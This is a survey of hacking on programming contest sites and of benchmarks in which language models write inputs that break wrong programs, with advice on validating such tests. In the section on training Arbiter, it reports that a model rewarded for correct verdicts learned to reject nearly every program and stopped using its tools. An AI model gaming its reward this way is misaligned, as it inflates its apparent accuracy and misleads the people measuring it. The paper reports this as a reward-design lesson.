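Some hacked programs contain a mistake that their author made on purpose. *What if “landmine codes” occur in hackable Codeforces contests?* (Zaoly, 2023) gives an example from a Division 4 round where the task was to count the positions in which a ten-letter word differs from "codeforces". One program was correct for every word except "xxxxxxxxxx", for which it printed −1. The successful hack used that word, which a random ten-letter word would match about once in 141 trillion tries.

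Zaoly suspected that the attacker had submitted the program from a second account to collect the 100 points for a hack. Hacks earn points in ordinary rounds but not in Division 4 or educational rounds. demitronization found similar planted cases in an educational round, so points can't be the only motive.

The best available figure for how common this is comes from REFUTE, a benchmark that tests whether language models can break wrong programs. To build it, Sinha and colleagues chose one wrong submission for each of 403 Codeforces problems and removed 58 that random tests could break. The 21 programs with planted constants mentioned earlier made up 6 per cent of the remaining 345.

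Planted programs may make up a much larger share of hacked programs. Sinha and colleagues preferred hacked submissions, but for most problems they had to use one that had failed the ordinary tests. Xu and colleagues counted only 42 programs in the finished benchmark whose mistakes the ordinary tests had missed. If all 21 planted programs had also passed those tests, they made up 21 of 63 such programs, or a third. The numbers are small and the assumption is unconfirmed, but 6 per cent is not a reliable estimate for a collection of hacked programs.

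*Codehacks* probably contains many hacks of this kind, since Hort and Moonen describe no step for removing them. In a test suite, their inputs only add running time. But the hacked programs distort a measurement that uses them as examples of wrong code, because a suite can catch a planted fault only if it contains the fault's constant. Sinha and colleagues found the planted lines easy to spot and expected that a language model could spot them too, but this requires access to the source code.

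### Which hacks reach the official tests

Not every successful hack joins the official suite, though many contestants assume it does. After a round in January 2025, djm03178 found that the suite for problem B had grown only from 10 pretests to 23 tests, although about 30 people seemed to have hacked the problem. djm03178 had made four different hacks with 1,000 cases each, and the organisers had added one of them. Around 300 programs passed the test that broke most of the others and then failed on this hack. The site names only the first test that a program fails, so later tests might have caught some of them anyway. *Codeforces Round 996's System Test has something wrong* (ShirayukiNoa, 2025), from the same month, links to an accepted program that a successful hack from the round would have broken.

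djm03178 could find no rule that requires organisers to add every hack, and saw only one good reason to leave some out, which is that they slow down the judging. In an earlier round with a great many hacks, the organisers had avoided this by combining them into one test file. This works for problems in which a single file can hold many separate cases.

Sometimes the organisers make a mistake. In *Hack tests not added for system testing*, djm03178 (2025) reported that six hacks from an August round were added to the tests only after the final judging. An organiser replied that they had clicked the button to add the hacks but forgotten to rebuild the test files, and corrected the results. The rules for hacks made after the contest seem to be followed no more reliably. A commenter under MikeMirzayanov's announcement of uphacks noticed that after one Division 3 round the site had added the uphacks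 but not the hacks from the open phase. After a later Division 4 round, it hadn't added the uphacks either.

The opposite mistake has changed contest results. Uphacks are supposed to affect only later practice, but in 2021 the site included some of them in the final judging of Round 702. galen_colin lost an unofficial first place three days after the contest, when a previously accepted program ran too slowly on the new tests. Mirzayanov explained that uphacking had started automatically before the delayed final judging, and declined to undo the results because it would take too much work. The same thing happened a few months later. ecnerwala (2021), in *Deltix Round Spring 2021 bug*, described falling from fifth to tenth place two days after a contest because of ten extra tests.

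A test suite downloaded from Codeforces may not include the hacks for its problems. A collector can find out only by running the hacked programs on the suite.

### Easier problems without hacks

Since about 2025, fewer new hacks have come from easy Division 2 problems, which used to supply the most. Late that year, djm03178 noticed that some rounds no longer allowed hacks on the four easiest Division 2 problems. Shortly afterwards, namespace_std wrote that most such problems had hacking disabled. Both said the restriction remained after the contest, so nobody could add uphacks.

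djm03178 could only guess at the reasons: contestants dislike having a program fail after the contest, and many think it unfair to earn points from other people's mistakes on easy problems. Um_nik had made the second argument a year earlier. In Um_nik's view, most hacks during a round happen when the setters have overlooked one popular mistake. Whoever happens to share a room with 15 people who made it can gain 1,500 points without being any better at solving problems. Um_nik admitted to having done no research on this. A coordinator had also told Um_nik that the pretests should now be the same as the full suite, which leaves little for a hacker to find. A reply on behalf of the site promised changes soon.

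Others wanted to end hacking during rounds because of cheating. Ashrayy (2024) suspected that some people lock a problem just to read other contestants' programs in their room.

Without hacks, contestants can't add the inputs that a weak test suite is missing. namespace_std submitted a program that stored large numbers in a type too small for them and noticed the mistake at once, but the program passed every test. Under the old rules, somebody could have added an input that breaks it. djm03178 also observed that when the full suite has to run during the contest, it can't contain many tests. Hort and Moonen downloaded their data before these complaints, so a newer collection should have fewer hacks on easy problems, even if the tests for those problems are no better.

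### Getting the programs along with the hacks

A hack is hard to use without the submission it targeted. The collector can't confirm that the hack works, tell whether the mistake in the submission was honest or planted, or find out whether two hacks exploit the same fault. The Universal Online Judge (UOJ) avoids most of these problems by publishing both hacks and submissions.

UOJ also reruns programs after each successful hack, so programs with the same fault usually fail together, leaving fewer targets for duplicate hacks. But the site is much smaller than Codeforces. From its about 2,000 hacks, Xu and colleagues kept 1,046 programs, with at most ten examples per problem. They removed hacks users made against their own programs for fun, programs with forgotten debugging code, and old programs that now finish in time on the site's faster computers.

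UOJ keeps each user's later submissions, so Xu and colleagues could often see how a user had repaired a hacked program. They collected 216 pairs of hacked and repaired programs that are at least 95 per cent alike. Each pair shows the mistake more clearly than the failing input does, unless the user only added a special case for the hack.

Xu and colleagues worked with UOJ and ran their tests through its internal interface. They offer other researchers access to this interface. They contradict themselves about the inputs, saying in one place that the site's openness let them collect pairs of programs and hack inputs, and in another that the added tests are not public. It would be best to ask the site before copying the inputs into a dataset.

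Whether hacks are public also matters when they are used to test a language model. Sinha and colleagues argue that a model can't look up the answers to their benchmark, because Codeforces shows the full input on which a program failed only in trivial cases. But Hort and Moonen got the complete input of most hacks through the API. Their download covers most of the period from which Sinha and colleagues took their problems, so *Codehacks* may contain some of the benchmark's answers.

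### A checklist for collectors

Fields to keep for each hack:

- the complete input, or the generator and its arguments
- the problem, with its constraints, time limit and checker
- the hacked program, if the site's rules allow it, with its language and compiler version
- the verdict, the expected output and the program's own output
- the date, and whether the hack comes from the round, the open phase or the week of uphacks
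- whether the official suite contains the input, and when the collector last checked
- the author's next accepted version of the program

Hacks to remove or merge:

- identical inputs for the same problem
- different inputs that break exactly the same programs, of which one or two short ones are enough
- hacks of planted faults, and hacks by users of their own programs
- replays of one program's random choices
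- time-limit hacks that no longer slow the program down enough on the current hardware

Inputs to regenerate:

- Inputs that the API has shortened. The visible part may reveal the pattern, for example if every number is a multiple of 107,897. The collector can then write a generator and check the result on a program with the same weakness.
- Attacks on library routines, which have to match the grader's compiler.
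- Large sets of small wrong-answer hacks for one problem. If the input format allows several cases per file, the collector can combine them into one test, but should also store them separately to be able to tell which case broke a program.

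## Generating hacks with language models

Collected hacks cover only the mistakes that contestants have made and that somebody has attacked. A language model can attack any program whose code it can read, including one that another model has just written. In the best result so far, from October 2026, a model broke 77 per cent of a set of wrong programs with one attempt at each. These programs had all passed a judge's standard tests, and only human hackers had broken them before.

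### The task

The model receives a problem statement and a program, and must produce a legal input on which the program fails. It usually writes a short generator that prints the input, because it can't reliably write out a test with 200,000 numbers. The expected output comes from the reference solution, as it does for a human hack.

One of the attacks in *CodeHacker* targets a program that fails for only three input values. The task was to write a number N as the sum of four different positive whole numbers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. The smallest such products are 6, 10 and 14, and the program always printed these three and N − 30. It fails when N − 30 equals one of the other three numbers, so it is wrong only for N = 36, 40 and 44. Random tests with N up to 200,000 would hit one of these values about once in 67,000 tries, but a model that reads the code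 can work them out directly.

### How CodeHacker attacks a program

*CodeHacker* targets programs that pass the tests in *CodeContests+* but fail the official suite. The system first repairs each problem's validator and checker. A language model then analyzes the target program with two tools. One runs the program on a small input to test a hypothesis, such as that it crashes if the graph is disconnected. The other runs Python, for instance to count the operations in the worst case.

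The analyst's instructions include a worked example, a program that adds up the squares from 1 to N in a 32-bit integer. Python shows that the sum for N = 1,000,000 is about 3.3·10^17, while the integer can hold only about 2.1 billion. The analyst then runs the program with N = 3 and gets 14, which is correct, so it reports an overflow on large inputs only. (The sum first exceeds the limit at N = 1,861, so even a fairly small test would do.)

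Three generators can turn such a suspicion into a test:

- *Stress*: The model writes a random generator that favours the largest sizes. It sees the problem statement but not the target's code, so this part produces random tests.
- *Semantic*: The model reads the code, follows the analyst's plan and writes a C++ program that prints an input aimed at the suspected mistake.
- *Anti-hash*: A lattice attack or a birthday search finds two colliding strings, and the semantic generator then has to place them where the target will compare them.

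The stress generator alone can be enough to break a target. One task was to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to n so that the product of their factorials is a perfect square. The target chose which numbers to leave out using fixed rules based on the remainder when n is divided by 4. These rules work for many small n, but the stress generator found a counterexample, n = 998,787.

If an attack fails, a repair loop returns the result to the model, which can revise its generator for up to five turns. Everything runs locally with Codeforces' compiler settings. *CodeHacker* warns researchers not to send automated attacks to public judges, because the extra load would slow the judges down for human contestants.

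The hack success rate depends heavily on whether the model reasons, meaning that it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers:

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.83% | 23.76% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.40% | |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 38.37% | 20.06% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash-Preview | 35.65% | |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.64% | 10.00% |

DeepSeek V3.2 breaks 2.7 times as many programs with reasoning as without it. With reasoning, its successful attacks also take fewer turns, an average of 1.24 instead of 2.45. *CodeHacker* concludes that a model has to derive a complex hack rather than recall or guess it. Part of the gap may come from the extra computation, since the non-reasoning version didn't get more attempts to match it.

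With GPT-5-Mini, removing one part at a time lowers the success rate by 4.8 percentage points for the repair loop, 1.5 for the analyst, 1.3 for the stress generator and 0.4 for the anti-hash generator. About 0.4 per cent of the submissions used a hash that the anti-hash generator could attack, and it broke all of them, so apparently no other part could replace it. The semantic generator, which probably accounts for most of the successes, was never removed.

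*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar attacker inside a system that solves contest problems. Its analyst recommends one of the same three routes. If that route finds nothing, the system tries the others, for up to three rounds by default, before it treats its own program as safe. After each round the attacker receives a reward that depends on the share of its inputs that were legal, the share of legal inputs that broke the program, and the severity of the failures. If 8 of 10 inputs are legal and 2 of those break the program, the first two shares are 0.8 and 0.25. The second share has the largest weight of the three components. The reward updates a stored record of which route tends to work on which kind of problem, and leaves the language model unchanged.

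### The first benchmarks

In February 2025, language models could rarely hack incorrect programs. Sinha and colleagues tested five models on the 324 programs of REFUTE, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, broke 8.9 per cent. Judging by its contest rating, the same model could have solved about 49 per cent of the problems from scratch. The two best models succeeded only about 4 per cent of the time on programs that human hackers had broken after the contest.

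The rate is low partly because Sinha and colleagues left out the easiest problems and all slow programs, as well as the programs that random tests could break. But the models also lacked skill, and knowing how to solve a problem evidently wasn't enough to find the mistake. Showing o3-mini a correct solution raised its rate only from 8.6 to 9.3 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the solution than without it.

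Yang and colleagues included a similar task in their benchmark TestCase-Eval, also published in 2025. The model sees one wrong program and has one attempt to write an input that makes it fail. Qwen3-32B had the highest success rate of the models, at 43.8 per cent, while two experienced contestants reached 93.3 per cent on a sample of 20 problems. The programs were easier to break than those in REFUTE, because they had failed Codeforces' ordinary tests and Yang and colleagues had not removed the ones that random inputs break.

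Without seeing the wrong programs, the experts caught only 56 per cent of them with a single input, so reading the code helped them a lot. Under the same conditions Qwen3-32B caught 50.8 per cent, more than when it could read the code. The two tasks use different samples of programs, so the drop may mean little. Still, the models of that time seem to have made little use of the code.

### Programs that only people had broken

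UOJ-Bench, which Xu and colleagues published in June 2026, has two sets of programs for a model to hack. The 479 Easy programs fail the standard tests of the Universal Online Judge. The 1,046 Hard programs are the hacked ones from the previous section, which had passed these tests. The model gets one attempt to write a Python script that prints the hack input.

In the main results, Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 61.38 per cent on the Easy set and 44.17 per cent on the Hard set. Xu and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models miss more than half of the hard faults. Their appendix contradicts this, listing GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort at 59.28 per cent for problems with an ordinary checker and 53.60 per cent for those with a special one, or about 59 per cent overall.

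Models can break programs for problems that they can't solve. Gemini 3 Pro broke 60 per cent of the Hard programs when it could solve the problem, and 30 per cent when it couldn't. It broke old and recent submissions at about the same rate, but it solved a smaller share of recent hard problems than of old ones. This suggests that it had memorized some published solutions but not hacks.

More attempts help a great deal. On a random sample of 100 Hard programs, Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 with up to 100 attempts at each. If every attempt on every program had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, the model would have been practically certain to break all 100. The other seven must therefore be much harder to break, and more attempts by the same model may never succeed.

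Cost limits how much a judge can use language models to generate hacks. Xu and colleagues found the small open model GPT-OSS-120B the most economical and allowed it at most 20,000 attempts, at about $1 per program. The site receives about 100,000 submissions a year, so they estimate that this would cost $100,000 annually, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging.

The true bill could be much higher. At the listed prices, one attempt costs about 0.06 cents, so 20,000 attempts cost almost $13. An average of $1 makes sense if the search stops at the first success and most wrong programs break early. But a correct program never breaks, so it would use all 20,000 attempts. The annual bill would then pass $100,000 if more than about 8 per cent of submissions were correct.

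Xu and colleagues also looked for mistakes that nobody had found. They collected 5,060 submissions that had passed every test on the site, including all earlier hacks, drawing more from problems with many past hacks. With repeated attempts, GPT-OSS-120B hacked over 10 per cent of them. With ten attempts per program, it hacked 5.32 per cent of them and 4.12 per cent of a separate, uniformly random sample of 4,854 accepted submissions, so the choice of problems explains only part of the result. At least one in 25 accepted programs on the site was therefore wrong, even though anyone had been able to hack them for years.

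### Paying a model for working counterexamples

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., October 2026) presents Arbiter, a model trained for a harder version of the task. Arbiter isn't given the information whether the program is wrong. It can run its own code in a sandbox, but it can't use the validator or the reference solution. At the end it gives a verdict, explains any suspected mistake and submits a generator for an input that should break the program.

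The obvious reward would pay for a correct verdict. Deng and colleagues tried this, and the model learned to guess. Since 85 per cent of the training programs were wrong, it could earn a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56 and 58 per cent, and its average use of tools fell from 4.9 calls per program to less than one. The final reward for a wrong program pays mainly for evidence:

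| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects the program | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| The stated kind of failure is right | 0.05 |

Accepting a correct program earns the full reward of 1.00, because no input can prove that a program is correct. A model can no longer score well by guessing. Always accepting earns 0.15 on average, and always rejecting and submitting a harmless legal input earns about 0.17. Breaking a program that the official tests had accepted adds 0.10.

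Deng and colleagues measured the result on UOJ-Bench and on their own benchmark, USACO-Judge. USACO-Judge has 900 programs, a third of them correct, for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Five people and five language models wrote the programs. The table gives hack success rates for one attempt at each wrong program. "All" also includes the easier halves of both benchmarks, and the cost covers only the text the model produces.

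| Model | UOJ-Bench, Hard | USACO-Judge, Hard | All | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 77.01% | 91.97% | 81.51% | $0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 67.06% | 87.61% | 75.69% | $1.13 |
| GLM-5.2, no tools | 57.33% | 79.03% | 66.29% | $0.26 |
| Arbiter, with tools | 50.66% | 79.38% | 62.67% | $0.0045 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with tools | 49.35% | 65.27% | 57.76% | $0.030 |
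| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with tools | 31.47% | 45.88% | 40.61% | $0.0063 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no tools | 10.85% | 21.65% | 16.10% | $0.0011 |

Training raised the rate from 40.61 per cent for the base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to 62.67 per cent for Arbiter. On the Hard part of UOJ-Bench, Arbiter tried to break 76 per cent of the wrong programs, up from 64 per cent, and 70 per cent of its legal inputs worked, up from 59 per cent.

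Arbiter also beats some much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which broke 51.91 per cent without tools. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 do better, but Arbiter is far cheaper. Checking 100,000 programs once would cost about $450 with Arbiter and about $29,000 with GPT-5.5. The Arbiter figure is about what the Universal Online Judge spends on ordinary judging, but it leaves out the cost of running the tools and reading the prompts.

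Arbiter also broke some programs that had full marks on the official USACO tests. One of these counted winning combinations among up to 200,000 cows, then ran a leftover loop whose number of steps was the square of the size of the largest group of identical cows. Arbiter first compared the program with a brute-force solution on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answers. It then targeted the loop by making all 200,000 cows identical, which forces 40 billion steps. Another program used 0 to mean "no lower limit given", although 0 was itself a legal limit. A 14-byte input with one number and a lower limit of 0 exposed the mistake.

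### Why these rates do not share a scale

The same model gets very different results in different studies, so the rise from 9 to 82 per cent in 20 months does not measure how much models improved. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning broke 64.83 per cent of the targets in *CodeHacker* and 25.43 per cent of the Hard programs in UOJ-Bench. Qwen3-32B reached 43.8 per cent in TestCase-Eval but only 23.64 per cent in *CodeHacker*, even though it had more attempts and more help there.

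The choice of targets probably matters most. Programs that fail a site's ordinary tests are easier to break than programs that pass them, and REFUTE deliberately removed the easiest targets. The number of attempts also differs, from a single input in TestCase-Eval to five turns and several generators in CodeHacker. In most of the benchmarks, the model is told that the program is wrong. Arbiter and the models compared with it had to judge whether the program was wrong, and accepting a wrong program counted as a failed hack.

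The results of Deng and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues can be compared on the 1,046 Hard programs that both used. Deng and colleagues ran these programs on their own copy of the judge, and GPT-OSS-120B broke 20.07 per cent of them, almost exactly the 20.17 per cent that Xu and colleagues had measured. The best published rate for one attempt on these programs rose from about 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 77 per cent for GPT-5.5. Both companies at the top of the table have since released stronger models, so the best current rate is probably higher.

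### Whether running code helps

Human hackers try things out, so one would expect models to benefit from seeing what a program does. The findings conflict:

- Sinha and colleagues let models run any code up to ten times. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent, but o3-mini fell from 8.6 to 6.8. The feedback did remove all of DeepSeek-R1's invalid inputs, of which there had been 45.
- In *CodeHacker*, the repair loop added more than any other part that the experiment removed.
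- Xu and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B after each failed attempt what had gone wrong. Over ten turns it did no better than with ten independent attempts.
- In the results of Deng and colleagues, tools raised the rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 16.10 to 40.61 per cent before any training.

The second finding is weaker than it looks, because removing the repair loop removes both the feedback and the extra attempts. Either could account for the 4.8 points. Xu and colleagues separated the two and found no benefit from the feedback.

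They tested a very limited kind of feedback, though. When a legal input fails to break the target, the model sees what the target printed, which is little help in deciding where to look next. A model with a sandbox can write a slow but reliable solution, compare it with the target on thousands of inputs and time the largest ones. That takes more computation. On the Hard part of UOJ-Bench, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote six times as much text with tools as without. But one attempt by Arbiter beat eight attempts by the base model without tools, and used only about half as much text as those eight combined. So at least for a model trained to use them, tools help more than extra attempts.

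The disappointing results of 2025 fit this explanation, because a search is reliable only if the solution it compares against is correct. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to write a random search with a brute-force solution, about 35 per cent of cases ended in a wrong counterexample, and faulty brute-force code caused 86 per cent of those. Newer models are better at writing brute-force solutions. A designer who already has a trusted reference solution can avoid the problem by letting the attacker run it. In the same experiment, this raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 4.0 to 15.1 per cent.

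### What still resists

Xu and colleagues looked at the programs that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't break in 100 attempts. Some use randomised heuristics, for which even an expert would struggle to construct a failing input. Others fail only on an extremely specific input. One such program merges many edges of a graph into a single edge and stores its weight as a fraction, with all arithmetic modulo the prime 998,244,353. It fails only if a denominator is a multiple of that prime, which happens on a random input with a chance of about one in a billion for each fraction. Many edges contribute to the denominator, so an attacker has to understand exactly how the program merges them and choose the weights to match, which a human hacker managed to do.

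These remaining cases also understate the difficulty, since the benchmark leaves out hacks that depend on randomness.

Slow programs are harder to break than programs that give wrong answers. GPT-5.2 broke 66 per cent of the Hard programs that give a wrong answer and 42 per cent of those that exceed the time limit. For Qwen3-32B in TestCase-Eval, the figures were 52 and 21 per cent. To break a slow program, the attacker has to find the worst case for its particular method and build it at full size, and a small experiment won't reveal that case. *Codehacks* also has few tests that catch slow programs, so a designer who combines collected and generated hacks still needs to check separately that the suite rejects them. Training helps to some extent, as Arbiter produced inputs of at least a megabyte more often than its base model did.

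Programs are also difficult to hack when a problem has several right answers, because the input must make the program print an invalid answer rather than just a different one. Gemini 3 Pro broke 46 per cent of the Hard programs judged by an ordinary checker but only 28 per cent of those judged by a special one.

A failed attack is therefore useful evidence that a program is correct, but not proof. Suppose 4 per cent of accepted programs are wrong, as in the random sample from the Universal Online Judge, and one attempt breaks 77 per cent of the wrong ones. About 1 per cent of the surviving programs would still be wrong. The real share is probably higher, because the 77 per cent was measured on mistakes that people had already found.

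## Checking that a hack proves the program wrong

A hack can appear to succeed against a correct program if the test is faulty. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) used five coding agents to look for mistakes in programs that a contest site had accepted. They confirmed mistakes in 906 programs, but another 1,094 failed only on inputs that the problem did not allow.

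A hack proves a program wrong only if three conditions hold:

1. The input is legal.
2. The expected output is correct.
3. The program fails again when someone else runs it on the same input under the site's conditions.

*CodeHacker* uses almost the same conditions, but the second only requires the reference solution to pass the test. The reference solution also supplies the expected output, so passing usually shows only that it ran within the limits.

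### How each condition can fail

A validator that is too loose lets false hacks through. One Codeforces problem about a party allows 2,000 people and at most 100,000 friendships. *CodeHacker* found that the validator in *CodeContests+* accepted as many friendships as 2,000 people can form, which is almost two million. A correct program designed for 100,000 friendships could exceed the time limit on such an input.

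A validator that is too strict rejects valid hacks. In one programming problem, memory blocks have size 2^b, with b from 0 to 29, but the validator required b to be at least 1, so it rejected every input containing a block of size 1.

*CodeHacker* repairs validators by having a language model attack them with illegal inputs that they should reject and unusual legal inputs that they should accept. Human experts had to help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, where the problem statement guaranteed a property that is hard to check, such as a graph having a route that visits every point exactly once.

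If the reference solution has a mistake, the expected output is wrong. Codeforces has a partial safeguard, because setters usually prepare several solutions that they mark as correct. If one of them fails on a hack, the attacker sees "Unexpected verdict", as a commenter explained to Leasier, who had received this message three times. The message indicates a problem without identifying it. In the first of Leasier's cases, the site later changed the verdict to a successful hack.

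jackylova_fan_fan_fan got the same message for a hack with 200,000 numbers. The cause was a supposedly correct solution running on PyPy, a fast version of Python, which failed on this input only some of the time.

Even a program without random choices can behave differently on another machine. Xie and colleagues warn that macOS limits the memory for nested function calls, which makes some correct programs crash, so their script runs only on Linux. Time-limit failures are the least reliable because they depend on processor speed. Xie and colleagues leave them out of all their claims, so their procedure cannot confirm that a program is too slow.

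### From 746 findings to 589

Xie and colleagues audited 20,375 accepted programs for 106 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, with test inputs written by agents. Each agent saw the problem statement and one accepted solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs per problem. The agents didn't see the programs under audit, so their inputs are not hacks of particular submissions, but the inputs have to meet the same three conditions as hacks.

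Xie and colleagues took the expected output from the majority of eight accepted programs for each problem. When that output was disputed, a brute-force program could determine the correct one. A language model wrote an input validator for each problem from the statement alone. It didn't see the inputs that had broken programs, so it couldn't adjust the rules to make those inputs valid. They used a validator only if it accepted every official test and rejected an empty input.

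One confirmed mistake is easy to check by hand. The task is to find the length of the longest substring that occurs twice without overlapping. For the text "aa" the answer is 1, but one accepted program prints 0 because it ignores one-letter repeats that involve the first letter.

The main count comes from a single agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. Its tests made 746 programs fail on which the official tests had found no wrong answer or crash. The table shows how many of these failures remained after checking.

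| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Official tests made the program exceed the time limit when rerun | 10 | 736 |
| Failure not reproducible | 7 | 729 |
| Other accepted programs outvoted the expected output | 125 | 604 |
| Floating-point difference within the permitted tolerance | 15 | 589 |

The 15 floating-point cases arose because the audit first compared outputs exactly, although some problems accept answers with a small rounding error.

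Of the 125 reversals, 123 came from a single problem, abc164_e, where the agent's tests seemed to break 123 of the 200 accepted programs in the sample. Xie and colleagues compared the outputs of all 200 and found that the majority disagreed with the eight reference programs, so they withdrew all 123 findings. This doesn't prove that the 123 programs are correct, since they could have formed the majority by themselves. But withdrawing the findings was cautious, because it can only make the final count too low.

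A majority vote can also be wrong, so it is useful for finding disputed outputs but unreliable for deciding which output is correct. In a second experiment, on recent Codeforces problems, the expected outputs came from three accepted human programs. For 15 inputs, more of the programs written by language models agreed on a different answer than gave the expected one. Xie and colleagues concluded that the human programs were right every time and that several models had made the same mistake. Brute force confirmed the human programs' answers for 13 of the inputs, and the other two were too large to check this way.

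Xie and colleagues argue that eight reference programs are more than enough, because three would have confirmed all 589 findings. One would have confirmed only 92.5 per cent, presumably because it sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the program under audit. However, they tested this only on the findings that had survived, leaving out the problem on which the eight programs had lost the vote. The comparison therefore shows how many real mistakes a small group of references would miss, but not how often the group would report a mistake that isn't there.

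The 589 findings also passed a later check. A language model that had not seen the expected outputs wrote new solutions, and their outputs matched the expected ones in every case. On one problem, the new solution was at first based on the same misreading of the statement as the wrong programs, and a brute-force check exposed the mistake.

### Illegal inputs from the other agents

Every input behind Codex's 589 findings was legal, but the other four agents were less reliable about this. When Xie and colleagues applied the same checks to all five agents, they dropped 1,094 programs because every input that broke them was illegal, and another 24 because of floating-point differences. They confirmed that 906 programs were wrong, including the 589 from Codex.

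Illegal inputs made up less than 4 per cent of each agent's tests, but they caused many false findings because one illegal input can make many correct programs fail. The sample had at most 200 accepted programs per problem, so illegal tests for as few as six problems could account for all 1,094 false findings. Some of the programs flagged may still be wrong, because Xie and colleagues did not look for legal inputs to replace the illegal ones.

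The validators seem fairly reliable. To test a selection of them, a different language model wrote 354 malformed inputs and 62 that had the right format but broke a rule, such as a tree containing a cycle. The validators rejected every input. Broken rules are harder to detect than malformed inputs, however, and 62 rejections in a row are still consistent with an error rate of almost 5 per cent, by the same formula that bounds the failure density after n passed tests.

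### Illegal tests in real contests

In August 2023, contestants in Codeforces Round 891 noticed that some of their programs had been wrongly rejected on test 7 of problem F. The task gave a list of numbers and many queries, each asking how many pairs had sum x and product y. The statement promised that x would never be 0, but test 7 contained queries with x = 0, and the site had accepted hacks with the same fault. The organisers corrected the tests and rejudged the programs, as Pa_sha (2023) announced. According to a commenter in a thread started by I_am_Polish_Girl, the organisers also cancelled the hacks with x = 0.

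Pa_sha wrote that the error had affected only a few people. The commenter looked at about 40 programs that had failed test 7 and found that only about six had failed solely because of the illegal queries. The others had also answered legal queries in the same test incorrectly. Similarly, when the University of Waterloo withdrew five illegal inputs after a contest, no verdict changed, because every program that had failed on them also failed on a legal input.

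After another incident, MikeMirzayanov added a warning for setters whose validator doesn't match the limits in the statement.

Illegal inputs can also make a test suite look better than it is. *CodeHacker* measured the tests in *CodeContests+* on 1,000 problems that need a special checker. Removing the illegal inputs lowered the TNR from 82.18 to 82.08 per cent, so about one wrong program in 1,000 had failed only on an illegal input, which does not show whether a program solves the task. *CodeHacker* calls this a masking effect. The TPR rose from 95.34 to 95.50 per cent because some correct programs had also failed on illegal inputs.

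Both changes are small because only 0.34 per cent of the tests in *CodeContests+* were illegal. The masking effect could be much larger in a suite with many more illegal tests, so anyone who compares the TNRs of two datasets should remove the illegal inputs first.

### What one illegal test does to a reward

A model writes eight Python programs for the earlier square-root task, in which n is at least 1. The three correct ones all call Python's exact integer square root. The suite has 100 legal tests, and the reward is all-or-nothing, so the three correct programs get 1 and the five wrong ones get 0.

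Now suppose the suite also contains n = −4. The reference solution counts upwards from 0, stops at once and prints 0, which becomes the expected output. Python's square-root function reports an error for negative numbers, so all three correct programs crash. All eight programs get a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from this problem, however many correct solutions it writes. If one correct program printed 0 for negative numbers, it alone would get the reward, and the model would learn to add a useless check.

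With a linear reward, the correct programs would still get 100/101, or 0.99. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a single good hack is enough to deny a wrong program any reward, but a single bad test can also deny a correct program any reward.

An average TPR can hide this damage. If one problem in 100 has a test that every correct program fails, the average falls by only about one point, but the model can never earn a reward on that problem. Even a low share of illegal tests can affect many problems. If 0.34 per cent of tests are illegal and they are spread at random, 29 per cent of suites with 100 tests contain at least one. In practice they probably cluster in fewer problems, and many do no harm. A designer can find the harmful ones by looking for problems on which most accepted programs fail.

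### Whether to trust an official verdict

When a new test breaks an accepted program, either the test or the official verdict must be wrong. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of contest problems with generated tests, assumes that the verdict is right. The system runs each test suite on accepted and rejected programs and reports the errors to a language model, which revises the tests. It is told to replace tests that "correct solutions" fail. The process ends when the suite passes at least 95 per cent of the accepted programs (the true positive rate, or TPR) and fails at least 90 per cent of the rejected ones (the true negative rate, or TNR), or after three rounds of revision.

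This rule can discard the most useful tests. If the official tests for the maximum-subarray problem contain no all-negative list, programs that start the best sum at 0 are accepted even though they fail on the list [−1]. The system would then treat [−1] as a faulty test, although it is legal and exposes a real mistake. A suite built this way tends to have the same gaps as the official tests.

Xie and colleagues treat such a test as a possible discovery. They have good reason to doubt official verdicts, because they audited accepted programs and found 906 confirmed mistakes, or 4.4 per cent of the total. KAN, one of the Codeforces organisers, has also asked users to report faults in the site's archive of more than 10,000 problems, such as incorrect tests and incorrect main solutions. Some contest submissions remain "accepted" on Codeforces even after an uphack has broken them.

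But most accepted programs are correct, and generated tests are often faulty. The first version of the tests by Cai and colleagues rejected 14 per cent of the accepted programs. If about 4.4 per cent of the accepted programs were really wrong, as on AtCoder, at least two thirds of the rejections were mistakes. The estimate is rough, because the problems are different and the AtCoder figure is a lower bound. Still, without further checks, a rejected program is more likely to have failed a faulty test than to be wrong. *CodeHacker* therefore goes too far when it says that a TPR well below 100 per cent implies successful hacks.

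Both approaches take their reference solutions from accepted programs. Cai and colleagues assume that all of these programs are right on any given input, while Xie and colleagues assume only that most are. The weaker assumption is safer, but it requires a validator, several reference solutions and sometimes a brute-force program for each problem.

A designer who can't run these checks should drop any test that breaks accepted programs. This loses some genuine hacks, but a faulty test could deny every correct program its reward. A designer who runs the checks can instead keep the test and relabel the programs it breaks as wrong. Tests that break a large share of accepted programs need the most careful checking, because the expected output may be wrong, as on abc164_e, or many contestants may have made the same mistake.

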